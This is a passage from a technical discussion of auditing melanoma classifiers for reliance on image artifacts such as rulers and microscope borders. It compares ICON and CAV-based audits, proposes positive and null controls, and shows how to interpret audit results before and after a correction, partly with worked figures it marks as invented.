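In the network that had never trained on the border, ICON gave the border less than 1% in the last two layers, however closely it matched melanoma in the audit images, while the linear probe gave it 12%. The team then took a network that did use the border and audited it for a timestamp that it had never been trained on. ICON again gave the timestamp under 1%, while the usual CAV gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on how often the timestamp appeared with the border.

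These results depend on the assumption that a network cannot rely on an artifact absent from its training data. Pewton and colleagues' experiment with dark corners contradicts that assumption, since a network trained without them classified nearly every lesion with large dark corners as melanoma. The microscope border is also a dark area around the lesion. If it affected the network in a similar way, ICON failed to detect that effect. Adding the border to the same images and comparing the network's outputs with and without it would have shown whether this happened.

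The team's measure of shortcut strength has a related weakness. It is the accuracy each network gains on test images prepared like its training images, which rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. The team therefore tested the networks with the strongest shortcut on the most images with a border, which would have increased the gain even if reliance had stayed the same. ICON used the same images for every network, so its rise does not have this problem, but nobody has yet compared its shares with the change in output from adding the border.

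ICON also assigns shared variance to whichever label ranks higher, which can exaggerate a correction's success. For example, an output might add lesion evidence with a weight of 1 to a ruler with a weight of 1.1. If a correction lowers the ruler's weight to 0.5, a little less than half the reliance remains, but the ruler now ranks below the lesion evidence and loses the variance they share. The ruler's share therefore depends on how strongly rulers and lesion evidence are correlated in the audit images.

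| Correlation in the audit images | Ruler's share before | Ruler's share after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 2% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the shortcut appears almost gone because the ruler has dropped to second place and lost the variance it shares with the lesion. Using an audit set in which the artifact is equally common in every diagnosis avoids most of this distortion.

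ICON is linear, so a ruler's opposite effects on large and small lesions can cancel out, as they can in a TCAV score. Such effects become part of the unexplained share, along with any artifact that nobody labelled. That share is about 55% of the output for the network without the shortcut, about 42% for the one trained with the border in 40% of melanomas, and at least 80% in the hidden layers. Even if ICON attributes only a small share to rulers, the network could still rely on them substantially in a form that ICON can't attribute.

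### Building controls for artifacts

Rahman and colleagues' controls concern structures inside the lesion. Controls for artifacts would be easier to build in one respect, because a team can paste rulers into a random half of the images. Random assignment balances lesion size, diagnosis and camera without matching. The other half needs a neutral edit of the same shape, or the control may learn to detect pasting instead of rulers.

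Natural artifacts could serve as positive controls, but they are riskier. Bissoto and colleagues trained accurate detectors for seven of them, but a detector for natural rulers may partly recognise the clinics that use rulers, just as the veil control probably recognised blood vessels.

The controls should also cover different kinds of artifact. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes three added to ISIC images: faint noise over the whole image, a square in a fixed position, and a square whose position varies between images. An audit that detects the squares may still miss the noise, just as the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested detected tags but missed blur.

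A detector that only finds rulers is an easy test for the audit. A partly corrected classifier may rely mostly on the lesion and only a little on rulers, so the team also needs melanoma classifiers whose reliance on rulers is weak and known. It can train them on images in which rulers predict the diagnosis to different degrees, as Rane and colleagues did with the border, and measure each classifier's reliance with paired images.

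The hardest controls are networks with hidden reliance. Neither Rane and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues tested their audits on corrected networks. Pahde and colleagues' vision transformer would be a useful case, because its sensitivity along the CAV had fallen to 0.00 while a black circle still lowered its accuracy by 50 points. An audit that detects reliance in ordinary networks but not in this one is unsuitable for evaluating that kind of correction.

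### Reading an audit before and after a correction

With such controls, a team can interpret a fall in the signal. The invented figures below are ruler effects divided by the spread of each network's raw scores. The margin above subtracts the largest other effect, but that would be a mistake here because rulers can cause harm without being the strongest influence on a melanoma classifier.

| Network | Audit C | Audit D |
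|---|---|---|
| Null classifiers, 95th percentile | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Control in which rulers flip 30% of diagnoses | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Control in which rulers flip 5% of diagnoses | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Classifier before correction | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Classifier after correction | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both audits correctly show a large effect before the correction, and after it both results are within the range of the null classifiers. For audit C, this suggests that rulers now flip fewer than 5% of diagnoses, because the weak control scored well above that range. Audit D can't distinguish the weak control from a null classifier, so its result is compatible with rulers still flipping 5% of diagnoses.

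If the signal before the correction had been only 0.38, neither audit would have shown that there was a shortcut to remove. A later fall to 0.10 would not be evidence that the correction worked, because retraining a null classifier could produce a similar change.

The choice of images can also make a correction look more effective than it is. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps of images without the tag gave little sign that a network relied on it, so both audits must include images with the artifact. For ICON and other methods based on association, the artifact should also be equally common in each diagnosis. A rise in ICON's unexplained share is a reason to run further tests, because the correction may have changed how the network encodes rulers without ending their influence.

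Audits matter most for shortcuts that are impractical to test with paired images, such as the traces of a particular camera, but good controls are also hardest to make for these shortcuts. Photographing the same lesions with two cameras would provide both a paired test and a set of controls, though it would require collecting new images.
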